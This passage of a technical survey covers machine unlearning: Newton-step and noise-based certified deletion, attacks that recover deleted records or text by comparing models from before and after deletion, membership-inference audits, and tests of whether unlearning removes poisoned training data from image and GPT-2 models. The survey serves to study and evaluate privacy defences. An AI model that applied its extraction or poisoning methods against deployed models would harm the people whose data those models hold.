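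More recent methods for language models often keep only the diagonal of the curvature matrix. *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers* (2025) uses a diagonal Fisher matrix, and *Lacuna Inc. at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) uses the diagonal estimate built into an optimiser called Sophia. The first justifies this by citing evidence that off-diagonal entries are smaller by a factor of about √n, where n is the number of weights. But each row has nearly n off-diagonal entries. With a million weights, each would be about a thousandth of the diagonal entry, but their sum could be about a thousand times the diagonal entry.

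McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, use K-FAC or EK-FAC instead. Their step is

w + η(G + λI)⁻¹∇L_Df(w),

where G is the Gauss–Newton matrix for the retained data, λ is the damping and η sets the length of the step. It raises the loss on the forget set as much as possible for a given small change in the model's outputs on the retained data. For a linear model at convergence, the same direction approximates retraining.

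The scrubbed model was compared with a retrained one on TOFU, a benchmark in which a language model is fine-tuned on questions and answers about fictitious authors and the data about some of them is then deleted. TOFU's "forget quality" score is the p-value of a test for differences between the scrubbed and retrained models. The test compares how strongly each model prefers correct answers about the deleted authors to similar wrong ones. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B (7 billion parameters). Its answer scores measure how much the model's answers overlap with the correct text.

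| Measure | 5% deleted: retrained | 5% deleted: scrubbed | 10% deleted: retrained | 10% deleted: scrubbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget quality | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Answers about deleted authors | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Answers about retained authors | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

The method had the best forget quality of any in the comparison. But a high p-value means only that the test found no difference in one statistic, and the scrubbed and retrained models differed greatly in other ways. The scrubbed model lost much of what it had learned about the retained authors. When asked about a deleted author's genre, it repeated fragments of her name, while the retrained model gave a fluent wrong answer. The method also changes only the feed-forward layers, so all the other weights keep the values they had after training on the deleted authors.

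McKinney and colleagues tried several step lengths and reported the model with the largest product of forget quality and general usefulness. Making this choice requires a retrained model.

A test on a smaller model, Phi-1.5, supports the use of K-FAC. The diagonal approximation also eventually reached a high forget quality, but it damaged the model's other abilities much more. K-FAC and EK-FAC performed about equally well, but K-FAC was faster. Fitting EK-FAC to all the retained data took about as long as retraining on the fine-tuning data.

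In another experiment, McKinney and colleagues tried to remove hazardous knowledge from Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on questions related to biological weapons fell from 64.3% to 30.1%, while accuracy on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.4% to 57.2%. The experiment shows that a curvature-based step can suppress a subject with little effect on general knowledge. It does not show that the step reproduces retraining, because they did not compare the model with a retrained one.

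### Conditions that make the prediction better

Regularisation usually improves the prediction. Bae and colleagues found that stronger weight decay reduced the overall disagreement between influence functions and retraining. Basu and colleagues found less uniform results, with three of their five networks on CIFAR-10 having higher correlations without weight decay. In their 2,600-weight network, the correlation began to fall when the decay factor exceeded 0.01.

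Training to convergence also helps, because it shrinks the non-convergence gap and makes the Gauss–Newton matrix a better substitute for the Hessian. It is most useful when training includes a penalty, because the loss gradients vanish if the network fits every example exactly.

Predictions of retraining are more accurate when the forget set is a small part of the data. Bae and colleagues found that the linearisation error rose sharply as they removed more examples, and that the warm-start gap also grew. Even MAGIC, which was nearly perfect with 1% of the data removed, was less accurate at 20%.

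The effect of depth is less clear. Basu and colleagues and Hong and colleagues found worse predictions in deeper networks, but Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship between depth and the size of their five gaps. Bae and colleagues did find a smaller linearisation error in wider networks, which behave more like linear models.

Starting both training runs from the same weights is not enough to make the quadratic step predict retraining well. Bae and colleagues retrained with the same random starting weights and batch order, and still found correlations near zero. Fine-tuning from a shared pre-trained network is more promising because the weights may move only a short distance. The linearised-network tests by Golatkar and colleagues combined such fine-tuning with a strong penalty and a small forget set, and produced some of the closest matches to retraining.

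## Networks built or trained so that a guarantee holds

An owner who expects deletion requests can plan for them before training. One option is to make the network linear in the weights that learn from deletable data, so that the loss is quadratic in those weights and the Newton step is exact. Another is to keep an ordinary network and add enough noise to hide the remaining difference from a retrained one, relying on a proof that does not need a quadratic loss.

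### A fixed core and linear user weights

In *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks*, Golatkar and colleagues divide the training data into core data, which nobody will ask to delete, and user data, which people may withdraw. They train an ordinary network on the core data and freeze its weights, w_c. Then they train a second set of weights, w_u, on the user data, using the model

f(x) = f_c(x) + ∇f_c(x) · w_u.

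Here f_c(x) is the core network's output, and the second term is the first-order effect of changing the core weights by w_u. The output is linear in w_u but still a complicated function of the image. Squared error plus the penalty ½μ‖w_u‖² is therefore a quadratic loss with one minimum.

In earlier tests, the same researchers trained an ordinary network and used a linearised one only to estimate the scrubbing step. Here they train and use the linearised network itself, so linearisation adds no error to the step.

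Suppose a one-weight network predicts w²x and training on the core data gives w = 1. The model for user data is then x + 2xu. Two users supply examples with x = 1 and outcomes 2 and 4. Ignoring the penalty, training gives u = 1 and a prediction of 3. If the second user withdraws, the gradient on the remaining example is 2 and the curvature is 4, so the Newton step lowers u to 0.5. The prediction becomes 2, the same as retraining u would give.

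Now suppose someone asks to delete a core example, and that w would have been 1.5 without it. The model for user data would then be 2.25x + 3xu, and the best u for the two users' examples would be 0.25 instead of 1. The Newton step on u cannot make this correction, and the theorem gives no guarantee for core data because it covers only the linear user weights. The owner would therefore have to retrain the core and then the user weights.

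This condition can exclude data that people might well want to delete. For photographs of aircraft and birds, Golatkar and colleagues added a random 30% of the training images to the core. On the aircraft images, this improved accuracy and reduced the information left after deletion, but the guarantee no longer covered the added images.

### Computing the step without the Hessian

The Hessian for the user weights is too large to store. Golatkar and colleagues instead find the step v = B⁻¹g, where g is the retained gradient, by minimising

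½vᵀBv − gᵀv.

The gradient of this expression is Bv − g, which is zero at the required step. In the example, the expression is 2v² − 2v, which is smallest at v = 0.5. The term vᵀBv is the sum of ‖∇f_c(x)·v‖² over the retained images, plus μ‖v‖². A modified forward pass can calculate each product ∇f_c(x)·v without building B, using about twice the compute of an ordinary forward pass.

They minimise the expression using random batches, but calculate g once from all the retained data. Estimating g from batches as well would be equivalent to fine-tuning on the retained data, which left more information in the weights and gave a higher test error for the same number of steps.

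The minimisation stops slightly short of the exact step, so they add Gaussian noise of the same size to every user weight. They then prove a bound on the information that remains about the deleted data. Up to constant factors, it is

[γ^τ(r²/σ² + d) + 1/(bσ²)] / [1 − (1 + α)γ^τ], with γ = 1 − μ²/β².

Here τ is the number of steps, r the fraction of data deleted, σ the size of the noise, d the number of user weights, b the batch size and β the largest curvature. The small positive number α must keep the denominator positive. The bound falls with more steps, larger batches or more noise.

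These trends are useful, but the bound can be enormous. Several experiments used μ = 0.0005. If β were 1, γ^τ would still be 0.9975 after 10,000 steps, and the full bound would exceed a million nats per weight. Dividing the length of the gradient residual by μ would give a better limit on the distance to the retrained minimum, but that limit is also loose when μ is small. At μ = 0.0005, a residual of length 0.001 would allow a distance of up to 2.

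The experimental results were much better than the bound. Golatkar and colleagues used a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet and deleted 10% of the user images in ten equal requests. The scrubbed models closely matched retrained ones on error rates, relearning time, output probabilities and a simple membership attack, while models treated with Fisher noise did not. To delete all the user data at once, the owner sets w_u to zero.

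The linearised model was about as accurate as an ordinary fine-tuned network, and more accurate than one with only its last layer fine-tuned. With standard rectified linear units, it did only slightly better than last-layer training, so the researchers used "leaky" units, which let through a small part of each negative input. They also linearised only the final layers. A stronger penalty made deletion easier but eventually reduced accuracy.

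### Later linearised models

A related 2021 method, linear quadratic fine-tuning, combines leaky units with a rescaled squared error and adjusted gradients. According to *Tangent Transformers for Composition, Privacy and Removal* (2023), this method made linearised ResNets about as accurate as ordinary ones on fine-tuning tasks. The same paper extends linearisation to transformers and gives a way to delete data without a Newton step.

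The owner splits the user data into shards, trains separate linear weights on each and averages them. The model is linear in these weights, so one model with the averaged weights gives the average of the separate models' outputs. If three shards give weights of 1, 2 and 6, the average is 3. To delete an example from the third shard, the owner drops that shard's weight, and the average becomes 1.5.

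This removal is exact for any loss function, because the parts of the model trained on the other shards never used the deleted example. But the model also loses what it learned from the rest of the third shard, unless the owner retrains that part. The result matches a model built from the remaining shards, which generally differs from one trained on all the retained data together.

*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) uses the tangent kernel to study what happens when someone fine-tunes a scrubbed model on harmless data. Its models represent facts as links between entities. An inexact deletion can disturb predictions about retained facts, and the training that repairs those predictions can also restore forgotten facts, because the kernel connects the retained and forgotten facts. According to the paper, earlier theory of linearised scrubbing did not cover training after the scrub. If the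 scrub is exact, however, the model has the same weights as a retrained model and will respond to later training in the same way.

### A damped Newton step with noise

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, apply a Newton step to an ordinary network, with two changes. They keep the length of the weight vector below a limit C during training, and they add λ to every diagonal entry of the Hessian:

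S(w) = w − (B + λI)⁻¹∇L_Dr(w) + noise.

Damping can correct a Newton step that goes the wrong way because of negative curvature. For the earlier loss ¼(w² − 1)², the undamped step from 0.5 went to −1. With damping λ = 1 it goes to 1, the minimum that gradient descent would reach. But with λ = 0.3 it goes to 8, and with λ = 10 it reaches only 0.54. *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks* (2024) chooses the damping automatically by adding a cubic penalty to the quadratic approximation. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compares damping to a squared penalty on the weights, although damping changes only the Hessian, not the gradient.

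Zhang and colleagues prove that, before noise, the step misses the retrained weights by at most

2C(κC + λ)/(λ + h),

where κ limits how fast the Hessian changes and h is its smallest eigenvalue. The proof uses the fact that two weight vectors of length at most C are at most 2C apart. They then add Gaussian noise in proportion to the bound.

If h is zero or negative, as it usually is in a deep network, the bound is at least 2C. An owner who skipped the Newton step could therefore prove a bound at least as good. The table shows results for an All-CNN with C = 20, so 2C is 40.

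| Damping λ | Calculated bound | Measured distance from retrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35,078 | 26.51 |
| 10 | 390 | 26.18 |
| 100 | 78.5 | 26.17 |
| 1,000 | 47.0 | 26.17 |
| 10,000 | 43.8 | 26.17 |

With very strong damping the network hardly moves, so 26.17 must be close to the original distance between the trained and retrained weights. Weaker damping allowed longer steps but brought the network no closer to the retrained weights. Consistent with this, accuracy on the forget set fell only from 88.0% to 87.8% after scrubbing, compared with 82.7% after retraining. Test accuracy stayed at 83.0%, but that is easy to achieve when the network barely changes.

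The calculated bounds are also too low. A correction to the paper adds a factor to the term for the error in approximating the inverse Hessian. The bounds in the table match the uncorrected formula, and the corrected formula would raise the last bound to roughly 2,700.

The certificate is very weak. Zhang and colleagues report values of ε from 100 to 5,000, with δ between 0.1 and 1. Even ε = 100 allows an outcome to be about 10⁴³ times as likely after scrubbing as after retraining, and δ = 1 allows any difference. They also set κ to 1 and h to 0 instead of measuring them, and acknowledge that this makes the calculated certificate imprecise.

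For the All-CNN, the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.001 per weight. If the scrubbed and retrained weights are 26.17 apart, the divergence for an attacker who knows the random seed is about 340 million nats.

### Noise during both training and deletion

In *Langevin Unlearning* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the model's owner trains it by gradient descent, adding Gaussian noise at each step and keeping the weights within a ball of fixed radius. After a deletion request, the owner continues the same noisy training on the retained data.

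In the four-number example, noisy training on 1, 2, 3 and 10 leaves the weight fluctuating around 4. After the 10 is removed, each step with a learning rate of 0.1 brings the average weight 30% closer to 2, so it is 2.06 after ten steps. The noise keeps the weight spread out while the average moves, so the distribution soon resembles that of noisy retraining.

Chien and colleagues prove that the difference between the distributions of models produced by deletion and by retraining shrinks exponentially with the number of deletion steps. They measure it by Rényi divergence, a relative of the KL divergence that gives more weight to rare but revealing outcomes. Deletion can be faster than retraining because it starts closer to the target. Replacing one of n training examples creates an initial divergence of order at most 1/n².

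The theorem covers non-convex losses whose gradients are bounded and change smoothly. However, the proven rate depends on a constant that can be very large. If the weights stay within a radius of 1, the learning rate is 0.01 and the noise parameter σ is 0.1, the bound on this constant exceeds e^20,000, so the guaranteed progress per step is practically zero.

Chien and colleagues acknowledge that the non-convex bound is too loose for practical use, and they test only logistic regression. In those tests, a single noisy step was enough to delete one example with accuracy similar to retraining. In one test at ε = 1, deleting 100 examples took up to about 2,500 steps, compared with 10,000 for retraining.

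### Noisy fine-tuning without assumptions about the loss

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, add noise only after a deletion request. They shorten the trained weight vector to length C₀ if it is longer, then fine-tune on the retained data with

w ← (1 − ημ)w − η clip(g) + noise,

where η is the learning rate, μ is the strength of weight decay, and clipping shortens the gradient g to at most C₁.

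The proof compares a run that starts from the original network with one that starts from the retrained network. They are initially at most 2C₀ apart. Because gradients are clipped, each step can add at most 2ηC₁ to this distance, however irregular the loss is. Weight decay shrinks the distance, and the noise masks what is left of it. The proof therefore needs no assumption about the loss or the original training method. It guarantees that the scrubbed network resembles a retrained network after the same noisy steps, not the retrained network itself.

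Spreading the noise over many steps lets the network learn between doses. Without weight decay, the noise variance that the theorem requires per step is

9 log(1/δ)(C₀ + C₁ηT)² / (ε²T),

where T is the number of steps. With C₀ = 20, C₁ = 10, η = 0.01, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the best choice is 200 steps with a variance of about 830 each. Adding all the noise at once would require a variance of about 37,600. Weight decay and a tighter calculation allowed a standard deviation of only 0.25 per step in one of the reported runs.

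In that run, ημ was 0.5, so weight decay halved the weights at each of 30 steps, shrinking the direct contribution of the original weights to less than a billionth of its initial size. Accuracy fell almost to zero, but after about one epoch (one pass through the data) of ordinary fine-tuning, the network overtook one being retrained. Koloskova and colleagues suggest that useful information survived the noise, but the repeated halving makes this doubtful. The noisy weights may just have been a better starting point than the usual random ones. Running the same procedure from random weights would test this explanation.

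The main CIFAR-10 network had only 20,000 weights. The table shows how many epochs it took to reach each accuracy after deleting 10% of the data, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001.

| Target accuracy | Retraining | All noise at once, then fine-tuning | Noisy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 |

Noisy fine-tuning saved 44% of the epochs at the 40% accuracy target but only 23% at the 50% target, and even 50% is low for CIFAR-10. In a larger test, Koloskova and colleagues froze a ResNet-18 trained on public images and applied their method only to a new three-layer classifier on top. The network reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 about 10% faster than retraining, and 60% on CIFAR-100 in 32 epochs instead of 34. The certificate covers the whole network because the frozen part was not trained on any of the deleted data. Mixed-privacy forgetting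 has the same requirement for its core.

### When the guarantee covers every starting point

*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) argues that noisy fine-tuning cannot guarantee both good accuracy and a real saving over retraining if its proof covers every possible starting network. Suppose that a few noisy steps from the trained network produce a bad model only 5% of the time. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, the same steps from random weights must then produce a bad model at most 13.6% of the time. Those few steps would therefore usually train a good model from scratch, so retraining would be just as fast.

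The argument applies to any method that fixes its number of steps in advance and makes all starting points nearly indistinguishable. It also assumes that retraining to a slightly weaker standard takes about as long as retraining to the original one.

Noisy fine-tuning can severely reduce accuracy. When Dolgova and Stich applied it to ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover after 300 ordinary fine-tuning steps. The length of the noise vector grows with the number of weights, so in a large network the noise can overwhelm the clipped gradient.

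A modified method divides the weight space into perpendicular blocks and adds noise to one block at a time, which makes each disturbance smaller. It also replaces the limit on all possible starting networks with an estimate of how far apart the trained and retrained networks usually are. Less noise is enough if this distance is small.

Dolgova and Stich estimate the distance by training ten pairs of networks with the same seeds, one on the original data and one on altered data, and choosing a high value from the results. Even the largest of ten distances is a weak limit, because if the pairs are interchangeable, the next pair has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding it, far above the certificate's δ of 0.00001. Dolgova and Stich state that the certificate depends on the distance limit, and that owners must estimate the limit again if the kind of deletion changes substantially.

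After deleting one CIFAR-10 class, the block-wise method classified 96.2% of the retained images correctly, compared with 100% for retraining, and test accuracy was 83.4% instead of 86.1%. It took 0.85 minutes, compared with 46.4 for retraining. That time can't include the ten pairs of training runs used to estimate the distance, so the method saves time only if the estimate is reused for many requests.

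*Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) also tries to avoid worst-case noise, by adjusting the amount to the examples deleted. It too fine-tunes on the retained data with noise, which saves work only if it takes far fewer steps than retraining.

### Which data each guarantee covers, and what remains optimal

| Method | Data covered | Main conditions | Guarantee in the experiments | Cost compared with retraining |
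|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear user weights (Golatkar and colleagues) | User data only | Fixed core, squared error with a penalty | Bound on information, no ε or δ | 2–3 passes instead of 50 |
| Damped Newton step (Zhang and colleagues) | All training data | Limited weights, smoothly changing Hessian | ε 100–5,000, δ 0.1–1 | Less than a tenth of the time |
| Langevin unlearning (Chien and colleagues) | All data used in noisy training | Noisy training, smooth loss | ε = 1, δ = 1/n, logistic regression only | Up to about 2,500 steps instead of 10,000 |
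| Noisy fine-tuning (Koloskova and colleagues) | All data that trained the noised weights | Clipping and noise | ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 | 23 epochs instead of 30, to reach 50% accuracy |
| Block-wise noise (Dolgova and Stich) | All training data | Valid limit on distance from retraining | δ = 0.00001, various ε | 0.85 minutes instead of 46.4, without calibration |

The optimality result for quadratic losses holds here only for the linear user weights. With the core fixed, the exact Newton step gives the same user weights as training them to convergence on the retained user data. Golatkar and colleagues approximated this step, so the procedure they ran was not quite optimal. They also added the same amount of noise in every direction, whereas the best noise under Proposition 4 generally varies by direction, depending on the curvature and the errors.

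For the ordinary networks, the certificates limit how well anyone can distinguish a scrubbed model from its reference. They do not show that the model is the most accurate one possible, since returning pure noise would also satisfy the definition. Dolgova and Stich also prove a minimum noise level for noisy fine-tuning, but this minimum applies only to one method of proof, and they note that another analysis might justify less noise.

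The choice therefore depends on whose data the owner may have to delete. If the core data will always be available and only a later dataset can change, linear user weights allow nearly exact deletion with little loss of accuracy. If people can withdraw the data that trained the core, the owner needs a method that covers the whole network. No such method tested here combines a strong unconditional certificate with high accuracy and much less computation than retraining.

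## Attacks and audits of models after deletion

Exact deletion protects a record only from people who see the new model but not the old one. In the four-number example, deleting one number lowered the weight from 4 to 2. Anyone who knows both weights and the number of records can calculate the deleted number, 4 × 4 − 3 × 2 = 10. The deletion was exact, because retraining without the 10 also gives 2, but it exposed the 10, which neither weight reveals on its own.

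### Recovering a deleted record from two linear models

The same subtraction works for linear regression with any number of features. Let w be the original weights and w_r the retrained ones. At convergence, the Newton step that uses only the forget set gives w_r = w + B⁻¹∇L_Df(w). Multiplying by B gives

B(w_r − w) = ∇L_Df(w).

The Hessian times the change in the weights is therefore the loss gradient of the deleted example. For squared error, this gradient is −e x, where x contains the example's features and e is its residual, so

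B(w − w_r) = e x.

This gives the attacker the features multiplied by e. Most regressions have an intercept, a feature that equals 1 for every example, so the intercept's entry in the result is e. Dividing the result by e gives x, and the outcome is xᵀw + e. In the four-number example the intercept is the only feature, so the result is 3 × 2 = 6 and the outcome is 4 + 6 = 10.

Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, showed that an attacker can do this without any of the training data. The attacker needs both sets of weights and estimates the Hessian from other data of the same kind. (The paper's formula for the factor that multiplies x mixes up the two Hessians, and in the four-number example it would give a weight change of 1.6 instead of 2. The factor cancels in the division, so the attack still works.)

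For losses that are not quadratic, the Newton step is approximate, so the recovered gradient is too. The gradient can also reveal the label of a deleted example. In a classifier, the gradient for each class's intercept is the predicted probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is correct, so only the correct class has a negative gradient. For example, if the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first is correct, the gradients are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

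Bertran and colleagues deleted one record at a time, fully retrained the model and compared the attack's reconstruction with the real record using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of features are proportional. For regressions that predicted income from US census survey data in three states, the reconstructions were almost perfect. They were less accurate for logistic regression, though many were still very similar to the real records. The attack also beat two simple baselines on images of digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 objects, even though the CIFAR-10 classifiers were at most 50.4% accurate.

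Linear models usually seem safe because they have few weights in which to store individual records. A strong membership attack that used one income model at a time did little better than guessing.

The attack assumes the owner deletes one record between releases. If the owner deletes the 3 and the 10 together, the subtraction gives only their sum, 4 × 4 − 2 × 1.5 = 13. Batching deletion requests therefore offers some protection, unless the attacker already knows the other records in the batch.

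### Recovering deleted text from two language models

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, attacked language models after exact deletion. They fine-tuned a model on a dataset, then fine-tuned the same pre-trained model again without 10% of the data. The attacker sees the word probabilities of both models and knows how a deleted passage begins. For each possible next word, the attack computes

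log q = log p_new + s (log p_old − log p_new),

where s is greater than 1, and picks the word with the highest score among those the old model considers plausible.

Suppose the old model gives "Monday" a probability of 0.6 and "Tuesday" 0.4, and the new model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The old model alone would continue with "Monday". With s = 2, "Monday" scores 0.9 × (0.6/0.9)² = 0.4 and "Tuesday" scores 0.1 × (0.4/0.1)² = 1.6. The attack picks "Tuesday" because deletion made that word much less likely, which suggests that it came from the deleted text.

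The table shows the percentage of deleted passages that the attacker could complete word for word.

| Deleted data and model | New model only | Old model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
| News, Llama-2-7B | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
| Fictitious authors, Phi-1.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| Fictitious authors, Llama-2-7B | 1.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| Biology papers, Phi-1.5 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 19.2 |
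| Biology papers, Llama-2-7B | 0.6 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

Deletion worked very well against an attacker who had only the new model, but an attacker who had kept the old model could extract more after the deletion than before it. On invented medical records, the second attacker's success rate rose from 14% to 21%.

The model from before a deletion is often still available. Anyone can keep a copy of a model with public weights, and companies that offer models as a service often keep earlier versions for rollback and debugging, according to *TRACE* (2026). That paper's attack targets approximate deletion and does not need the beginning of the deleted text. It compares the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words) from before and after deletion to find candidate words, then assembles them into fluent sequences.

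### Exposing people who did not ask for deletion

Deletion can also reveal other people's data. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, give the median as a simple example. Suppose a company publishes the median of five salaries (20, 30, 40, 50 and 60), and the person who earns 60 asks for deletion. With four salaries left, the company publishes the lower of the middle two, so the figure changes from 40 to 30. This reveals the salary of the person who earns 30, who did not ask for deletion.

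The median reveals someone's salary even without a deletion, so Cohen and colleagues also analyse tasks that an owner can do privately once. In one task, the owner counts the values whose number of occurrences leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. One record changes this count by at most 1, so adding a little noise hides any individual.

Suppose an attacker has contributed many copies of every possible value, and the number of copies of each is a multiple of three. The attacker deletes two copies of one value. Dividing the number of remaining copies by three then leaves a remainder of 1, or 2 if another person also holds that value, so the attacker can tell from the count whether such a person exists. Deleting a third copy makes the attacker's number of copies a multiple of three again, ready for the next question. By asking about many groups of values, the attacker can reconstruct almost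 all the other people's data unless the error in the answers grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible values.

This version needs many of the attacker's own records. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for a related task, the number can be tiny compared with the dataset, as long as it grows with the dataset's size, however slowly. Their result applies to every definition of deletion that exact retraining satisfies. A certificate that allows for adaptive requests also doesn't prevent the attack if it only guarantees a match with retraining.

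They propose a different requirement, which protects the remaining records but not the deleted ones. Deletion requests must reveal nothing about the remaining records beyond what the first model and the deleted values already reveal. Publishing exact sums meets this requirement, because anyone who knows the original sum of 16 and the deleted 10 can already work out that the new sum is 6.

### The price of hiding the change

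Enough noise can protect the deleted record. If the owner adds independent Gaussian noise with variance 0.1 to the weight of each model in the four-number example, the attacker can still typically estimate the deleted number, 10, to within 1.6, even though that much noise was enough to hide a scrubbing error of about 0.1. Raising the attacker's typical error to 10 would require noise with variance 4 in each model, which would add 6 to the expected retained loss.

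Larger datasets need less noise. With 1,000 numbers, the attacker has to multiply each mean by about 1,000, which also multiplies the noise, so a standard deviation of only 0.01 would make the estimate wrong by about 14. But more weights require more noise in total, and every new release gives the attacker another measurement. Differential privacy can cover the whole sequence of releases, but Cohen and colleagues point to earlier work showing that for some tasks this makes the answers much less accurate than protecting a single release.

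For language models, Wu and colleagues tried adding noise to every training step. Enough noise made the two-model attack only about as effective as an attack on the old model alone, but the model then learned almost nothing about the retained data from fine-tuning. Adding ten times as much unrelated text as they had deleted barely weakened the attack.

### Comparing scrubbed models with retrained ones

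Approximate deletion can leak information about the deleted data even to someone who sees only the model after deletion. Auditors usually test for this leak with membership attacks, in which an attacker tries to distinguish models that were trained on an example and then scrubbed of it from models that were never trained on it.

A weak attack can make a poor scrubbing method look effective. Suppose an easy image gets a confidence of 0.95 from retrained models and 0.99 from scrubbed ones, while a hard image gets 0.40 from the retrained models and 0.60 from the scrubbed ones. No single threshold separates the two kinds of model for both images, but an attacker who uses a threshold of 0.97 for the easy image and 0.50 for the hard one can always tell them apart.

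Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, measured how much this matters. They trained 256 ResNet-18 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and ran each scrubbing method 40 times per network, each time deleting 200 images of one class. For every image, their attack fits one normal distribution to the confidence of scrubbed networks and another to the confidence of networks never trained on that image. It then checks which distribution better fits the confidence of the network under attack.

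Before any deletion, this image-by-image attack and a standard one that treats all images alike were both right more than 78% of the time. After deletion with the two best methods, the standard attack fell below 55%, where 50% is chance. The image-by-image attack's advantage over chance was two to three times as large. Both attacks ranked the methods in a similar order, so an attack that needs less compute may be good enough to compare methods even if it understates the leak.

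The results also differed widely between images, which the averages did not show. Every method made some deleted images easier to identify than before deletion. One method, which reverses the gradient on the forget set while training on the retained set, made nearly 70% of the retained images easier to identify. Training again on the retained images may strengthen the network's memory of them.

Hayes and colleagues found larger leaks in PaLM 2, a language model they fine-tuned on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 they planned to delete. The image-by-image attack, adapted to text, stayed more than 80% accurate for invented personal details and false answers. For random strings, deletion worked best after two passes and then got worse, because the model began to give the strings a suspiciously low probability. The researchers tried to prevent this by no longer training on a string once its probability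 had fallen far enough, but the attack was still more than 75% accurate, partly because deleting the other strings kept lowering that probability.

### The NeurIPS 2023 competition

A public competition tested whether better methods were possible. The 1,121 teams had to remove the influence of some people's photographs from a network that estimated age from faces, in about a fifth of the time retraining would take. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes the scoring and the results.

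For each deleted photograph, the organisers compared the confidence of 512 scrubbed networks with that of 512 retrained ones. They tried many attacks based on thresholds and kept the most successful. If an attack misclassifies a fraction a of the scrubbed networks and b of the retrained ones, the estimate of ε is

max{ log((1 − δ − a)/b), log((1 − δ − b)/a) }.

With δ = 0, a = 0.05 and b = 0.4, the two terms are 0.9 and 2.5, so the estimate is 2.5. The second term is larger because the attack almost never misses a scrubbed network, even though it often fails to recognise a retrained one. The final score combined these estimates with accuracy on retained and new photographs.

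Several of the leading entries beat earlier methods, including SCRUB, but the entrants had an advantage because they had designed their methods for this score. None of the seven entries that Triantafillou and colleagues analysed used a Newton step. Most first damaged the network, for example by resetting some layers or adding noise, and then repaired it by training on the retained photographs. The entry that forgot best also lost a lot of accuracy.

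Researchers often measure forgetting by the difference in forget-set accuracy between scrubbed and retrained networks. The analysis also tested this measure and found that methods with similar differences had very different values of the competition's forgetting score. This weakens the evidence from the earlier error-rate comparisons of Fisher forgetting and the linearised method.

A reliable test takes a lot of compute. The most thorough version in the analysis trained 1,024 new networks of each kind for every estimate and repeated this up to 20 times. An owner who needed such a test for each deletion would do better to retrain once. The test is worth running only if a method that passes on one forget set also works on others, and some of the leading entries did not transfer well to a second dataset.

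### Deleting poisoned data

Membership tests can also miss effects that matter to the model's users. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) planted harmful examples in the training data, then gave eight scrubbing methods the complete list of examples to delete. Each method could use up to 10% of the original training compute. The models were a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 language model fine-tuned on film reviews.

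One kind of poison was meant to lower accuracy on all images. With 2.5% of the images poisoned, test accuracy was 69.6%, and retraining without them gave 89.2%. Further training on the clean images raised accuracy to 86.7%, and SCRUB raised it to 84.2%. The paper calls SCRUB a complete failure against this poison, but by its own figures SCRUB recovered about three-quarters of the lost accuracy. Retraining only the last layers lowered accuracy to 43.3%. No method removed every kind of poison, and ordinary further training generally failed against poisons that made the model misclassify a few chosen inputs.

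Pawelczyk and colleagues also designed a data poison for auditing deletion. They added a different pattern of faint random noise to each image in a subset of the training data and recorded the patterns. After deletion, they checked whether the model's sensitivity to changes in each image still correlated with that image's pattern. A model that never saw the pattern would show no correlation on average. This test needs one trained model instead of hundreds, and it detected remaining influence from the poisoned images in networks that had done well on a standard membership test.

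The researchers suggest two reasons for the failures and tested them on linear models. Poisoned examples moved the weights much farther than the same number of ordinary examples did. The poisoned examples also moved the weights in directions almost perpendicular to the gradient of the clean data, so further training on clean data made little progress.

The quadratic theory predicts this if the poison shifts the weights mainly in directions where the retained loss is flat. Suppose two weights have curvatures of 100 and 0.01, and the poison has moved them by 0.1 and 10. The retained gradient is then (10, 0.1), which is almost perpendicular to the shift of (0.1, 10). A gradient descent step therefore moves the first weight 100 times as far as the second. A Newton step divides each entry of the gradient by its curvature and corrects both weights exactly. None of the eight methods was a Newton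 step, so the experiments do not show whether one would remove the poison from a deep network.

Even a tiny forget set can require a large correction in a network. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) constructs a case in which retraining produces a feature that the original network lacks, no matter how small the deleted share of the data is. Methods that only weaken existing features cannot create that feature. For strongly convex losses, by contrast, deleting a small enough share of the data moves the minimum only slightly.

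### Checking the test before the method

Gulati and Wunder (November 2026) showed in *Deletion You Can Check* that a common test can report failure even when deletion is exact. They fine-tuned two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and retrained each without 200 of the records. They then measured how well a membership score separated those records from supposedly unseen ones. On this measure, 0.5 is chance, and values near 0 or 1 mean good separation.

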